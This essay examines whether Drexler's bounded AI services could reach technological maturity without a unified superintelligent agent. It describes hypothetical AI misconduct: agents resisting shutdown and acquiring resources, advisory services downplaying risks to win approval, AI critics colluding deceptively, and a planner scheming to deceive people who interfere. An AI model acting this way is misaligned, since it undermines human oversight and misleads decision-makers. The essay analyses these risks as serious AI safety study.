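# Could comprehensive AI services reach technological maturity without a unified superintelligent agent?

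## What are AI services, unified agents and technological maturity?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general ability comes from a large pool of AI systems, each doing a bounded task, rather than from a single machine with its own aims. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the model in documents he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018. He sets it out most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He was responding to an older view, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, in which AI research leads to one superintelligent agent, which would be far better than people at almost everything and would act on the world to pursue its own goals.

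Many people who fear such an agent want nobody to build one. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race towards superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in a statement for the non-profit Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions to go with them.

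How much a civilisation would lose by banning unified superintelligent agents depends on whether it could still acquire every important technology without one. If the hardest technologies, such as a cure for ageing or ships that reach other stars, are beyond any research effort without a superintelligent agent in charge, a civilisation that never builds one gives up those technologies for good. If a pool of bounded services could develop them, the civilisation loses some time at most.

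### Services and agents

An AI service is an AI system that performs a task for a client, delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. The client may be a person or another program. Drexler's example is language translation, where the system receives text and the task ends when it returns the translation.

That description bounds the result, the resources and the time, but it doesn't limit how good the translator can be or how much it can know. A system that knows a lot of history, chemistry and engineering will translate better than one that doesn't, so Drexler thinks the best translators would be superintelligent-level, meaning far better than the best humans at the task. They would still have no plans for the world. If developers optimise a translator for efficiency as well as quality, the optimisation tends to remove any computation spent on something other than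 the text in hand.

A unified agent is a single AI system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited time. An example would be an AI that an owner puts in charge of a company and tells to make it prosper. That task never ends, so the AI always has a reason to raise money, acquire more computers, improve its own abilities and keep anyone from switching it off, because each of these helps with nearly any goal that has no end date. Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals, and much of the worry about superintelligence comes from them.

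Drexler points out that the same aims would be a nuisance in a translator, because self-preservation would divert effort from translating. He takes his premise from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately aims for. If that is true, a very intelligent system can also have a small goal with a fixed end date.

Engineers also use the word "agent" for much more limited systems, such as those that learn by trial and error and act in separate episodes, each with a beginning and an end. These systems count as services under the definition in the glossary of the online forum LessWrong. So does a coding agent that works on a program all day, hands back the result and stops, even if it shows plenty of initiative while working. It would be a unified agent only if a single system had both general abilities and open-ended goals.

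CAIS results when services cover every task, including developing new services. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by Effective Altruism, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He chose a different word because people who say AGI usually have an agent in mind. He judges whether a pool of AI resources counts as general intelligence by what it can do in aggregate: theoretical physics, biomedical research, spacecraft design, and developing the next generation of AI systems.

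Drexler thinks the case for treating such a pool of services as one big agent with many parts is very weak. A client can put a question to one service and then take the answer to a competing service, or to one dedicated to criticizing it. Modeling the pool as a single agent assumes that the client has no such choice. Rational parts also don't have to form a rational whole with one set of goals, as the ordinary game theory of competing people shows.

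He does concede, though, that people could combine services into a unitary agent, and that agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally from a badly arranged set of services. A civilisation with CAIS has all the parts of a unified agent, so whether it ends up with one depends on how people arrange and monitor those parts.

### What "tool AI" can mean

Proposals to do without a superintelligent agent are often called "tool AI". According to the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the idea apparently came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a 2011 discussion. His example was Google Maps. In a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that the software is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It works out a route and shows it to the driver,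 who is free to ignore it. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry, the term usually referred to a *general* AI that people use as a tool, so such a tool could be enormously capable.

Later proposals often have something weaker in mind, and the argument gets muddled unless three things stay apart:

- **Narrow tools** do one kind of task, or a range of tasks at or below human level. With only these to hand, humans still choose the goals, join the parts and judge the results. Research done this way is tool-limited research.
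- **Superintelligent-level services** are far better than the best humans at their tasks, and those tasks can include planning a research programme and checking its results. No unified agent is in charge of them. This is what Drexler defends.
- **A unified agent** may be no cleverer than the best services. What sets it apart is that one system holds the abilities and pursues open-ended goals with them.

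Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposes a form of tool AI that is much closer to the narrow tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers a system high in one of these fairly harmless and thinks a system high in two needs careful handling. He wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. His main instrument is a hard cap on the computation used to train an AI system and to run it. He would support the cap with strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems and regulation that gets tougher as the risk rises.

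The chapter *Engineering the future* still allows narrow systems that beat every human at one thing, such as the Go program AlphaGo, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. So "at or below human level" fits only the general systems among Aguirre's tools. He also sketches how a developer might divide a fixed computing budget, with about half going to a general model and the other half to training in a few fields where the system would then be superhuman.

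He thinks control has to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already have a duty to give the public this for other safety-critical machines. The standard is demanding for AI, and he admits that formal proofs of such properties have so far worked only for quite short programs.

The two proposals are most similar on composite systems. Aguirre would allow many components to work together under human oversight, provided that no single component comes near AGI, and in a footnote he cites Drexler's services as a developed form of the idea. But Aguirre caps the general components at about human level, whereas Drexler sets no cap. They also differ on whether humans or AI would do the thinking. Aguirre writes that for better nuclear physics, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" In Drexler's model, the pool of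 services could do the physics.

Aguirre acknowledges that his version is slower. It will take longer to cure all diseases, which he calls "a real cost". He also quotes an estimate by the economist Michael Webb that language models of the GPT-4 generation, even if no bigger ones followed, would be enough to power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Even if Webb is right, 30 years of such growth would probably still leave a civilisation a long way from the limits of what physics allows, and the estimate doesn't cover what happens after that.

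An argument that human researchers with good tools will eventually get stuck counts against relying on Aguirre's tools for everything, but it counts against Drexler's model only if it also applies when superintelligent-level services do the research. A success by a very strong AI system supports Drexler's model only if the system was doing bounded work, and it is weak evidence that research under a cap would succeed.

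### Technological maturity

Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) defines technological maturity as attaining capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The definition is broad because Bostrom uses "technology" for techniques, processes and institutions as well as machines, and he counts sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping.

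Bostrom's reason for thinking that a civilisation might reach technological maturity comes from an earlier paper. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", civilisation will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The summary in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* entry is broader and covers all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's restriction to important basic capabilities makes his claim easier to defend, because a few missing gadgets would not refute it.

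The idea behind the conjecture is that funding choices affect when and in what order capabilities arrive, but hardly affect whether they arrive. Funders may neglect a line of research for a century, but instruments and general understanding improve in the meantime. Eventually, either somebody finds another way to reach the same capability or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

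The conjecture would nearly settle the question for AI services, because research without a unified agent would be another path, perhaps a slow one, to the same capabilities. But Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology, and he gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort never reaches it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues. The second would happen if only a superintelligent agent could invent a certain technology and a civilisation refused to build one. Anyone who thinks the agent is indispensable therefore has to reject the conjecture, at least for such a civilisation.

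The other way out is to accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met. Research might effectively cease before the work is complete, for instance because each new idea takes more resources than the last until almost no one pursues them. Bostrom treats a lasting plateau as one of four broad families of human futures. Slow progress alone does not count as ceasing. For most of history, as he notes, technology developed too slowly for the change to be discernible, yet it still accumulated. The word "effectively" leaves some room to argue that research has ceased if it is so slow that the universe would run down before it was complete.

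If a superintelligent agent is a possible and important technology, then technological maturity, strictly defined, includes the ability to build one. A mature civilisation would not have to use that ability. Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply using it, and several countries today could make nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. A civilisation relying on AI services would, however, have to learn how to build a superintelligent agent without the help of one.

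If superintelligent agents are possible, it must be possible in principle to develop the technology to build one without already having one, since the first has to be built without help from an earlier one. Drexler goes further and expects unified agents, if they come, to appear in a world that already has superintelligent-level services, which could develop such agents as one of their products. It is harder to know whether services could also develop all the technology beyond that point, because an agent might keep making discoveries that a pool of services might not.

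Strict maturity is also more than many people need. Those who care about the very long future mostly want to know whether civilisation could spread beyond the solar system, and space-expansion technology is a much smaller set of capabilities. It is the technology needed to send self-sustaining settlements to other stars and galaxies, or to send self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Engineers would have to solve problems of propulsion, reliability and automated manufacturing, but they would not have to bring economic productivity anywhere near its physical maximum. Research could therefore pass this lower threshold and still stall well short of maturity, so the answer for space expansion may differ from the answer for maturity.

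Both thresholds concern what is technically possible, not what is politically likely. Drexler offers his model partly as a description of how AI development already works and partly as a recommendation, which developers could ignore even if every technical claim in his report were correct. Aguirre thinks the main thing missing is political and social will. He would let humanity as a whole decide later to build more powerful and more independent systems, once it knows how to do so safely. By contrast, a civilisation that *never* builds a unified agent has to maintain its restraint for as long as the research takes, which may be centuries, while its own services make such an agent easier and easier to build.

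## How could bounded AI services do all research and development?

Drexler's case for services starts from the premise that AI systems come from research and development. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), he says that AI systems perform tasks and will in future be able to automate human tasks "(and more)". Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". He concludes that automating AI research leads to recursive improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that this leads to comprehensive services.

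### Research as a set of tasks

In the 2019 report, Drexler lists what people who develop AI do. They devise training algorithms, write benchmarks, look for better network architectures and design chips. Those who turn the results into products consult customers, build and test prototypes, and monitor the products after release. He calls these tasks loosely coupled, meaning that someone doing one task needs little from the others beyond their results. A chip designer has to know which calculations a training algorithm uses most, but doesn't have to be able to invent the algorithm. None of the tasks requires universal competence, so a system that automates one of them doesn't need it either.

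The central argument has three lines:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time.
2. The tasks in AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all the tasks in AI research.

The words "by hypothesis" mean that Drexler assumes the first line without arguing for it. He is writing for people who already expect AI to equal humans at everything, and he points out that they must then expect it to equal humans at AI research too. Nothing in the argument is specific to AI research, so the same three lines would work for rocket engineering or cancer biology.

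When Drexler wrote the report, automation had not got very far. Researchers had used machine learning to find better network architectures, better training settings and better versions of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. But a person still had to define the range of options to search. Drexler expected this job, and fundamental innovation generally, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He still thought partial automation would matter a great deal, because testing human ideas faster speeds up the rest of the work, including the next round of automation.

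### Improvement without a self

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers pictured this as a single system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks the explosion is possible but sees no role for such a system.

In his account, developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the system that does the building can stay unchanged. One service designs a chip, another uses the chip to train a model, and a third tests the model. If the new model is better at designing chips, the developers replace the old chip designer with it. AI has then improved AI, although each system was fixed software while it worked.

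His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example from the history of the field. Training a neural network requires gradients, which are formulas for how each internal number affects the error. Researchers used to work these out by hand for every new family of models, and made mistakes. Then Theano and similar programs automated the algebra, which let many more people try many more designs. Theano helped to produce the field that went on to build better tools, though it didn't improve itself.

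Drexler also separates learning from competence, which people often confuse because humans do both with the same brain. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but is still intelligent, because the scientist's solutions are still brilliant. Developers routinely separate the two when they train a model and then release a fixed version. Developers of self-driving cars can collect experience from the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. A thousand cars would accumulate experience a thousand times as fast as one car learning alone. Drexler therefore thinks self-modification would usually be the worse engineering choice, even where it is possible.

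By June 2026, some of this was happening at the large AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was beginning to change how AI is built, and that its leading models had sped up coding, debugging and research. This leads to what is usually called "recursive self-improvement". Drexler would drop the "self", since a model that helps write its successor's code is helping to build a different system.

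Drexler expects the automation of AI research to approach completeness, with people setting its objectives and monitoring it from outside the loop. This leaves open whether they would slow it down. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), a clear and mostly sympathetic account of Drexler's report, describes a weaker form of automation, in which AI services are tools and human researchers still have to apply their insights and build the new systems. Alexander thinks automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project".

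### How a request finds a service

A pool of thousands of services is useless if nobody can find the right one or get several to work together. Human organisations already have this problem. A chemical company needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers and accountants, as well as managers who can coordinate them without knowing much organic chemistry. Drexler remarks that all of today's superhuman competence is in organisations of this kind. His model treats coordination as another task, performed by one or more services.

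Drexler found a small version of the same arrangement in a 2017 translation system. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to just a few of the system's thousands of small neural networks. These networks started out alike but came to specialise in narrow aspects of grammar and meaning during training, although no one had assigned them these roles. The design could increase the system's capacity up to a thousandfold.

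For matching requests to services on a large scale, Drexler suggests embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an item, such as a picture or a sentence, so that similar items get similar lists. Each list can then serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with tens or thousands of dimensions. The proposal is to put requests and services into the same space and to train the network so that a request lands close to the services that would do it well. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

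$$\cos\theta = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

Here *t* is the embedding of the task and *s* is the embedding of a service. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. In a space with many dimensions, it is close to 0 for nearly any two random directions, so a value well above 0 is a sign that the service is relevant. The embeddings would have to capture the kind of task, its subject, the form of output the client wants, and conditions such as how quickly the client needs the answer or whether lives depend on it.

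Searching such a space is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba was using it to recommend products from a stock of billions.

He pictures the services as tiles that cover parts of this space, with broad services as large tiles. If a request lands on a tile, that service handles it. If it lands in a gap, it passes to a second layer of services, which create new services through metalearning, in which a system learns how to learn new tasks quickly. Their first answer is slow and expensive because they have to gather data and train a new service. A third layer below them does full AI research for a whole domain, trying out new architectures, training algorithms and datasets. It is even slower and more expensive but can handle a wider range of requests. Once a layer has filled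 a gap, the new tile handles later requests of a similar kind.

Drexler is more confident that services could cover the space of tasks than he is about how tasks would be matched to services, and he says the overall picture would hold if another way of matching worked better. Language models have taken over a good part of that job. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* notes that they can understand a request, propose a solution, choose and use tools, and review the results. As a result, services have turned out to be fewer and much broader than the report led one to expect. Their breadth doesn't make them agents in the sense that matters here, because a service is bounded by its task, not by how much it knows.

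Frontier research consists largely of requests unlike anything the network met in training, and an embedding is least reliable for such requests. Alexander raises a similar doubt about planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are few past cases to learn from and people rely on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. By his account, Drexler agrees that such work may need new architectures, with broad models of the world and an ability to learn on the fly, but replies that the result would still be a service. That may well be right, but it assumes that the bottom layer can produce a service for any task. Tiling explains how a pool with that ability could be organised, but doesn't show that any pool will have it.

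### Designing a launch vehicle

Drexler works out his scheme in most detail for engineering design, though still in general terms. Elsewhere in the report, he names the design and management of space transportation systems as a job that services could do together under human direction. Here is how the scheme would apply to a new launch vehicle.

Suppose a space agency wants a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes into low Earth orbit and fly fifty times. Its engineers work out a rough concept with a conversational service, using ordinary language and sketches. Another service translates the concept into a formal specification covering payload, orbit, cost, acceptable failure rate and so on. It also adds requirements the engineers took for granted, such as keeping spent stages away from towns. It identifies these using a model that predicts what people approve and disapprove of.

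Then several design services compete. Each generates a candidate, simulates it, scores it against the specification, alters it and tries again, perhaps millions of times. They can start from a shared library of earlier designs and add their own to it. Drexler expects the real components to be more specialised than this outline implies, since aerospace structural engineering and chip design use very different methods. A design service would therefore use other services for combustion, structures, guidance and whatever else the rocket needs.

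Sooner or later one of them needs a service that doesn't exist, perhaps one that can predict how a new alloy in the fuel tank will crack over fifty flights. There are already services that do something fairly similar, predicting fatigue in aircraft wings. A service-building service takes the most similar of these and trains it further on test results for the alloy. If there aren't any test results, somebody has to make samples and break them, and this part of the project can go no faster than the laboratory work.

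Meanwhile, other services look for faults in the leading designs and report possible failures to the agency and its regulator. They succeed by finding problems, whether or not the rocket ever flies. Drexler thinks that even very intelligent proposers and critics would collude deceptively only under "peculiar and fragile preconditions", which developers can avoid by using systems with different training and opposed roles. Simulation and criticism are not enough to certify a rocket, so technicians and robots build engines, fire them on a test stand and fly prototypes. The developers of the design services use the measurements to improve the next version.

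The agency's directors make the final choice. They get a short list of designs with estimates of cost, payload and risk, and the list leaves out any design that another one beats on every count. There is a trap at this point, because a service that gets credit for what happens after it gives its advice has a reason to manipulate the directors. If *a* is a piece of advice and a rejected proposal counts as zero, such a service would choose the *a* that maximises

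$$P(\text{accepted} \mid a) \times V(a),$$

where *V(a)* is the expected value of the result if the directors follow the advice. Making the risks look smaller raises the first factor. Drexler's remedy is to train the service to maximise *V(a)* alone, so that persuasion gains it nothing. He admits that the market may still reward systems whose advice is pleasant to hear.

Drexler treats biomedical research the same way. Writers on AI safety have worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating "cure cancer" as one task for one system to learn. They would instead automate separate tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, reviewing proposals and allocating money. Physicians, patients, regulators and legislators would keep their current roles.

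In a recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler offers a human precedent for the launch vehicle: spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything about them and no unified agent controls the whole project. This is good evidence that division of labour is enough for very large engineering projects. It is weaker evidence about basic science, because people looking for a new theory often can't define success in advance, as rocket engineers can.

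### Why agents would add little

Drexler considers two reasons why people might still build unified agents. Self-improving AI might produce them almost unavoidably, or they might be so valuable that developers could not resist building them. He thinks the first reason fails because AI can improve without a self that does the improving. He rejects the second because he argues that unified agents would offer "no compelling value".

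People want AI to drive the car, prove the theorem or design the spacecraft, he says, and none of these services needs every competence. Clients as a group do need a general ability to add new competences, and services that build other services provide it. An agent able to do all research would need the same abilities internally, including some equivalent of a whole AI research department. He writes that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". Combining everything into one closed system adds integration work and makes it harder for developers to test the parts separately, replace one that fails, or have a rival system check the results.

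A system that could rebuild itself into a superintelligence would have to be very good at AI development before it was very good at everything else. Its makers could use that skill at that earlier stage in ordinary research, which would produce better services straight away. Drexler therefore calls agents "useful products, not necessary components" of AI development. He expects somebody to build the dangerous kind of agent eventually unless others prevent it, if only because people have dreamed of it for so long, and he concedes that services will make it easier to build.

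In 2019 it was reasonable to say that building general ability into one system would be harder than assembling it from specialists. Since then, developers have trained single language models that translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so general ability in one system was easier to get than the report suggests. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* correctly replies that developers still combine such models into larger systems and give copies of them thousands of different roles, but the claim that a unified agent would be especially hard to build now looks weak. The claim that research doesn't need such an agent still holds, provided that services can divide up long projects without losing too much, which many of Drexler's critics doubt.

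### What the argument establishes

The three-line argument is valid. If AI can come to automate all human tasks, it can come to automate the ones in AI research. The argument's strength therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI can come to automate all human tasks. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* calls the comprehensive automation of research tasks "a question of timelines, not outcomes", but that conclusion also assumes that AI will eventually match and exceed human ability across technical fields.

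The best recent challenge to the hypothesis comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they have had a chance to practise, and that for most tasks the material for practice doesn't exist. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work on the internet, but for most other jobs there is only writing *about* the work. He compares training on that to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't help without material to learn from. He doesn't think simulation would help either, because automated researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether their simulated tests measured the real skill. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the program repairs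 that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

If Reed is right, AI could fully automate AI research and still not be able to do everything else. The second and third lines of Drexler's argument would hold for AI while the first was still false for most of the economy. But Reed is disputing the idea that superintelligence in every field would follow *quickly*, from inside a data centre. He says he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the missing data to come from using AI in the real world. In Drexler's scheme, services already work for clients, and that experience feeds back into development. The objection therefore seems stronger against a superintelligent agent confined to a data centre than against a widely used pool of services. It is also weaker where physical tests or logic can check the results, as with an engine on a test stand or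 a computer-checkable proof, than in politics or business. For the launch vehicle, the objection still implies a delay, since the services get better at rockets only as fast as people build and fly them.

AI could also eventually take over each task without ever doing all of them at once, because new tasks may keep appearing that humans have to do at first. Drexler allows for this by calling automation "asymptotically" complete, which means that it approaches completeness without necessarily reaching it. If the remaining human work is small but unavoidable, it could limit how fast everything else proceeds.

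He also says that automation can raise the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". This yield is progress divided by human effort. If effort falls towards zero, the yield grows without limit even when progress stays the same from year to year, and it can keep growing for a while when progress is slowing down. So the claim is compatible with a plateau.

Even if Drexler's argument so far is right, it shows at most that services could develop every technology that a unified agent could. It would follow that services could reach technological maturity only if a unified agent could develop every technology that maturity requires, and nothing in the argument about services supports that assumption. If one of those technologies depends on experiments that no civilisation could ever have the resources to run, neither an agent nor services could develop it.

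Drexler uses "comprehensive" in place of "general", so he holds that anyone who thinks an agent could do something CAIS can't has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. The full set *S* can trivially do whatever an agent can, because it includes the service of building unified agents. But a civilisation that never builds such an agent has to leave that service unused, and the definition doesn't show that the remaining services could do everything an agent could. The case then depends on the more substantial arguments that research divides into tasks and that whatever goes on inside an agent could also go on in the open.

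People who expect agents to do the research often make the same jump from automated research to the limits of technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wants people to think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. That is a fair request whichever kind of AI does the work. Even if we knew that an AI excelled at research tasks, we would still know little about how many of them lie between today's technology and a Dyson sphere, or what resources each would require.

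Services don't need to match agents to reach maturity either. Suppose an agent could reach it in a century, while services, slowed by handovers and reviews, needed ten thousand years. The services would be a hundred times slower, but they would still reach maturity as long as research never effectively stopped and the civilisation lasted that long.

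## Can long research projects be divided among services as well as a unified agent could do them?

Some of Drexler's critics doubt that services could carry out a long research project, because it may not be possible to divide it into bounded tasks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this case in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), which he wrote after several months of conversations with Drexler. He is sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he is much more sceptical of Drexler's account of what happens after that.

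His main objection is that making services more powerful makes it harder to ensure that each is safe on its own, but making them less powerful makes it harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that predicts how an alloy will crack is fairly easy to check, but designing a rocket takes hundreds of such services, and something has to fit their results together. A service that designs the whole rocket avoids most of that work, but its developers have to trust a system that understands rockets, factories and the officials who approve designs.

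Drexler rejects the part about safety. In "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" (January 2025), an instalment of his *AI Prospects* series, he answered that people don't have to trust entities smarter than they are. He explains in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (online by January 2026) that a system can be trustworthy because its parts compete with, criticise and monitor one another, even if no single part is reliable. That helps only if the project has separate parts. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), reads Drexler's whole argument as being about "lumpiness" in tasks, roughly how much of the work a single system has to do in one piece.

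### Work that does not split cleanly

Ngo gives writing his own essay as an example of a lumpy task. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. He had formed that impression by talking and reading, drawing on a wide range of other things he knew, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

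That split would probably work badly, but the definition of a service doesn't require it. One service could do the reading, form the impression and write the essay, and the task would still have a result and an end. The services in a pool only need to be large enough to handle the largest piece of work that can't be divided. The mathematician Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly in secret, and perhaps nobody could have divided the proof into tasks in advance. Seven years of one person's thinking is a large task for a single service, but it is finite. Scientists have made all their discoveries so far within careers of a few decades, with papers, instruments and students carrying longer work from one career to the next.

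Future discoveries might need a mind that can hold far more at once than Wiles could. But a service can also be larger than a human mind, because the definition of a service sets no maximum size. Only an endless piece of research would be too big for every possible service. Larger services are harder to check, though, so civilisation would give up some safety to gain capability, as we would expect from Ngo's dilemma.

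In *The Platform*, Drexler divides projects into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, but adds that these stages overlap and interact. An engine that fails testing, for example, has to be redesigned, perhaps dozens of times. If a different service takes over each time, it has to reconstruct what the previous one understood, some of which will be missing from the files. A unified agent with a good memory would avoid this work.

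### One model in many roles

People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo infers that if many services need similar faculties, it will be more efficient to unify those services in one entity, especially one that can pick up a new task quickly without retraining. He thinks such an entity would be the kind of AGI that people were originally worried about, rather than a service.

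In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that Drexler's report had missed the importance of foundation models, which are large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. He had understood the report to describe developers training a new model for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. He acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this, and said Drexler could not be blamed for the omission because the report appeared shortly before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2.

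Barnett used invented numbers to show why separate training is so wasteful. Suppose it costs \$1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer can spend \$999 billion on a general model and then \$1 billion adapting it to each task. The costs of automating *n* tasks, in billions of dollars, are

$$C_{\text{separate}} = 1000\,n \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_{\text{shared}} = 999 + n.$$

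The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for a thousand tasks, separate training costs \$1,000 trillion and the shared model costs just under \$2 trillion. Barnett concluded that automation would come more suddenly than the report suggests, because a developer who can afford the general model can automate almost everything. He also expected that only a few firms could afford one, so most of the world's AI services would be derived from a few general models.

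These savings come from sharing a model, which doesn't require sharing a goal. One copy can design an engine while a second criticises the design and a third writes up the tests, each in its own episode with its own instructions. Shared faculties therefore favour a single general model, but Ngo needs another argument to get from there to a single agent. In a 2023 update, Drexler admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He now thought that generality makes specialisation easier, since a developer can fit a broad model to a narrow role with some extra training or just a prompt. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

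Much of the services model still holds under Barnett's revision. Developers still train a model and then use fixed copies of it, and those copies still work on tasks that have a defined end. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services rather than an inscrutable independent agent.

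The claim that services can check one another independently is weaker. Barnett warned that problems in a base model might carry over to everything developers build from it. Drexler's precautions against collusion, such as different training for each role, are less effective against a blind spot that all the copies inherited. If the base model is wrong about turbulence, the copy that designs an engine and the copy that reviews it may both approve a bad design whose faults show up only when the engine is fired.

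### Structure that people can follow

Ngo objects to Drexler's view that people should specify, or at least understand, what each module of an AI does and how it connects to the others. He has no objection to modules themselves. Even in 2019, developers often got better results by training a system end to end, from raw input to final output, than by designing the intermediate stages themselves. Ngo thinks this is because people aren't smart enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like. Insisting on structures that people can understand would therefore make a system very uncompetitive.

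He also sees why Drexler can't drop the requirement. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of a human brain would be one, and a combination of such services could be unsafe in all the usual ways. Similarly, a developer could cut an agent's century of work into one-day episodes, saving its whole memory every evening and loading it again every morning. Each episode would be bounded, but the series would still be a unified agent. The division is meaningful only if someone outside can say what each piece is for, check it and give the job to another service.

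How much is lost by dividing a project among services depends on where the work is divided. Drexler considers end-to-end training compatible with his model as a way to build individual services, so people don't have to understand how a design service works internally. They only have to understand its inputs and outputs, such as a specification, a drawing or a table of measurements. This loses little in engineering, where firms already work through documents like these. Early theoretical work is harder to divide. A physicist may work from a hunch for months before being able to write it down, and a service that has to hand over its work in the second week would probably lose the hunch. Giving the service more time is the obvious remedy, but that again means a larger service that is harder to check.

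### Who holds the plan?

Even if every service is bounded, something has to decide which ones to use and in what order. Ngo thinks this overseer would need superhuman planning ability, broad knowledge of the world and probably "arbitrarily long episodes", because it has to see complicated plans through. If it is also goal-oriented, it can use all the other services to pursue its goal. He accepts that many services will naturally be short-sighted, but thinks it is much less clear that the overseer will be.

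In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers by describing how institutions handle ambitious projects. Planning teams propose alternatives and decision-makers choose between them. Operational units then carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, others watch for problems, and the planners revise the plan. Drexler pointed out in his 2019 report that such organisations can outdo any of their members without a unified agent in charge. But human organisations are made up of people, who have general intelligence and ambitions that last for decades, and some projects succeed because a few stubborn people refuse to give up on them. We therefore can't infer from human organisations whether one would work if *every* part of it were bounded.

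Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, suggested a simpler arrangement. A plan maker spends an hour writing a plan, and a plan executor performs the next step of a plan already under way. If the executor reports that a step has failed, the plan maker gets another hour to plan. Both services are bounded, but together they can work on a task of any length because the aim is in the written plan and doesn't have to persist in either service.

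Shah first thought that this pair would have none of the convergent instrumental goals that Bostrom describes. A critic then asked why a plan maker told to cure cancer couldn't spend its hour on a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah agreed that he had been wrong and said the dangerous subgoals could still appear, but in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it, which should make them easier to find and fix. This seems right as long as people read and can understand the plans, but a plan for fifty years of nuclear physics research might run to millions of pages.

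His more general point was about time horizons. The methods of 2019 trained AI systems to do well within an episode, and it was unclear how anyone would use them to get very long-term planning. Suppose that an episode has *T* steps and the system maximises its expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

so that nothing after step *T* counts. Acquiring extra computers costs *c*, and after a delay of *d* steps they add *b* to the reward at every remaining step. Getting them is worthwhile only if

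$$b\,(T-d) > c.$$

The condition eventually holds for any positive *b* if the task never ends, because *T* then has no limit. For a task that ends within a few hours, the computers will usually arrive too late to be worth acquiring.

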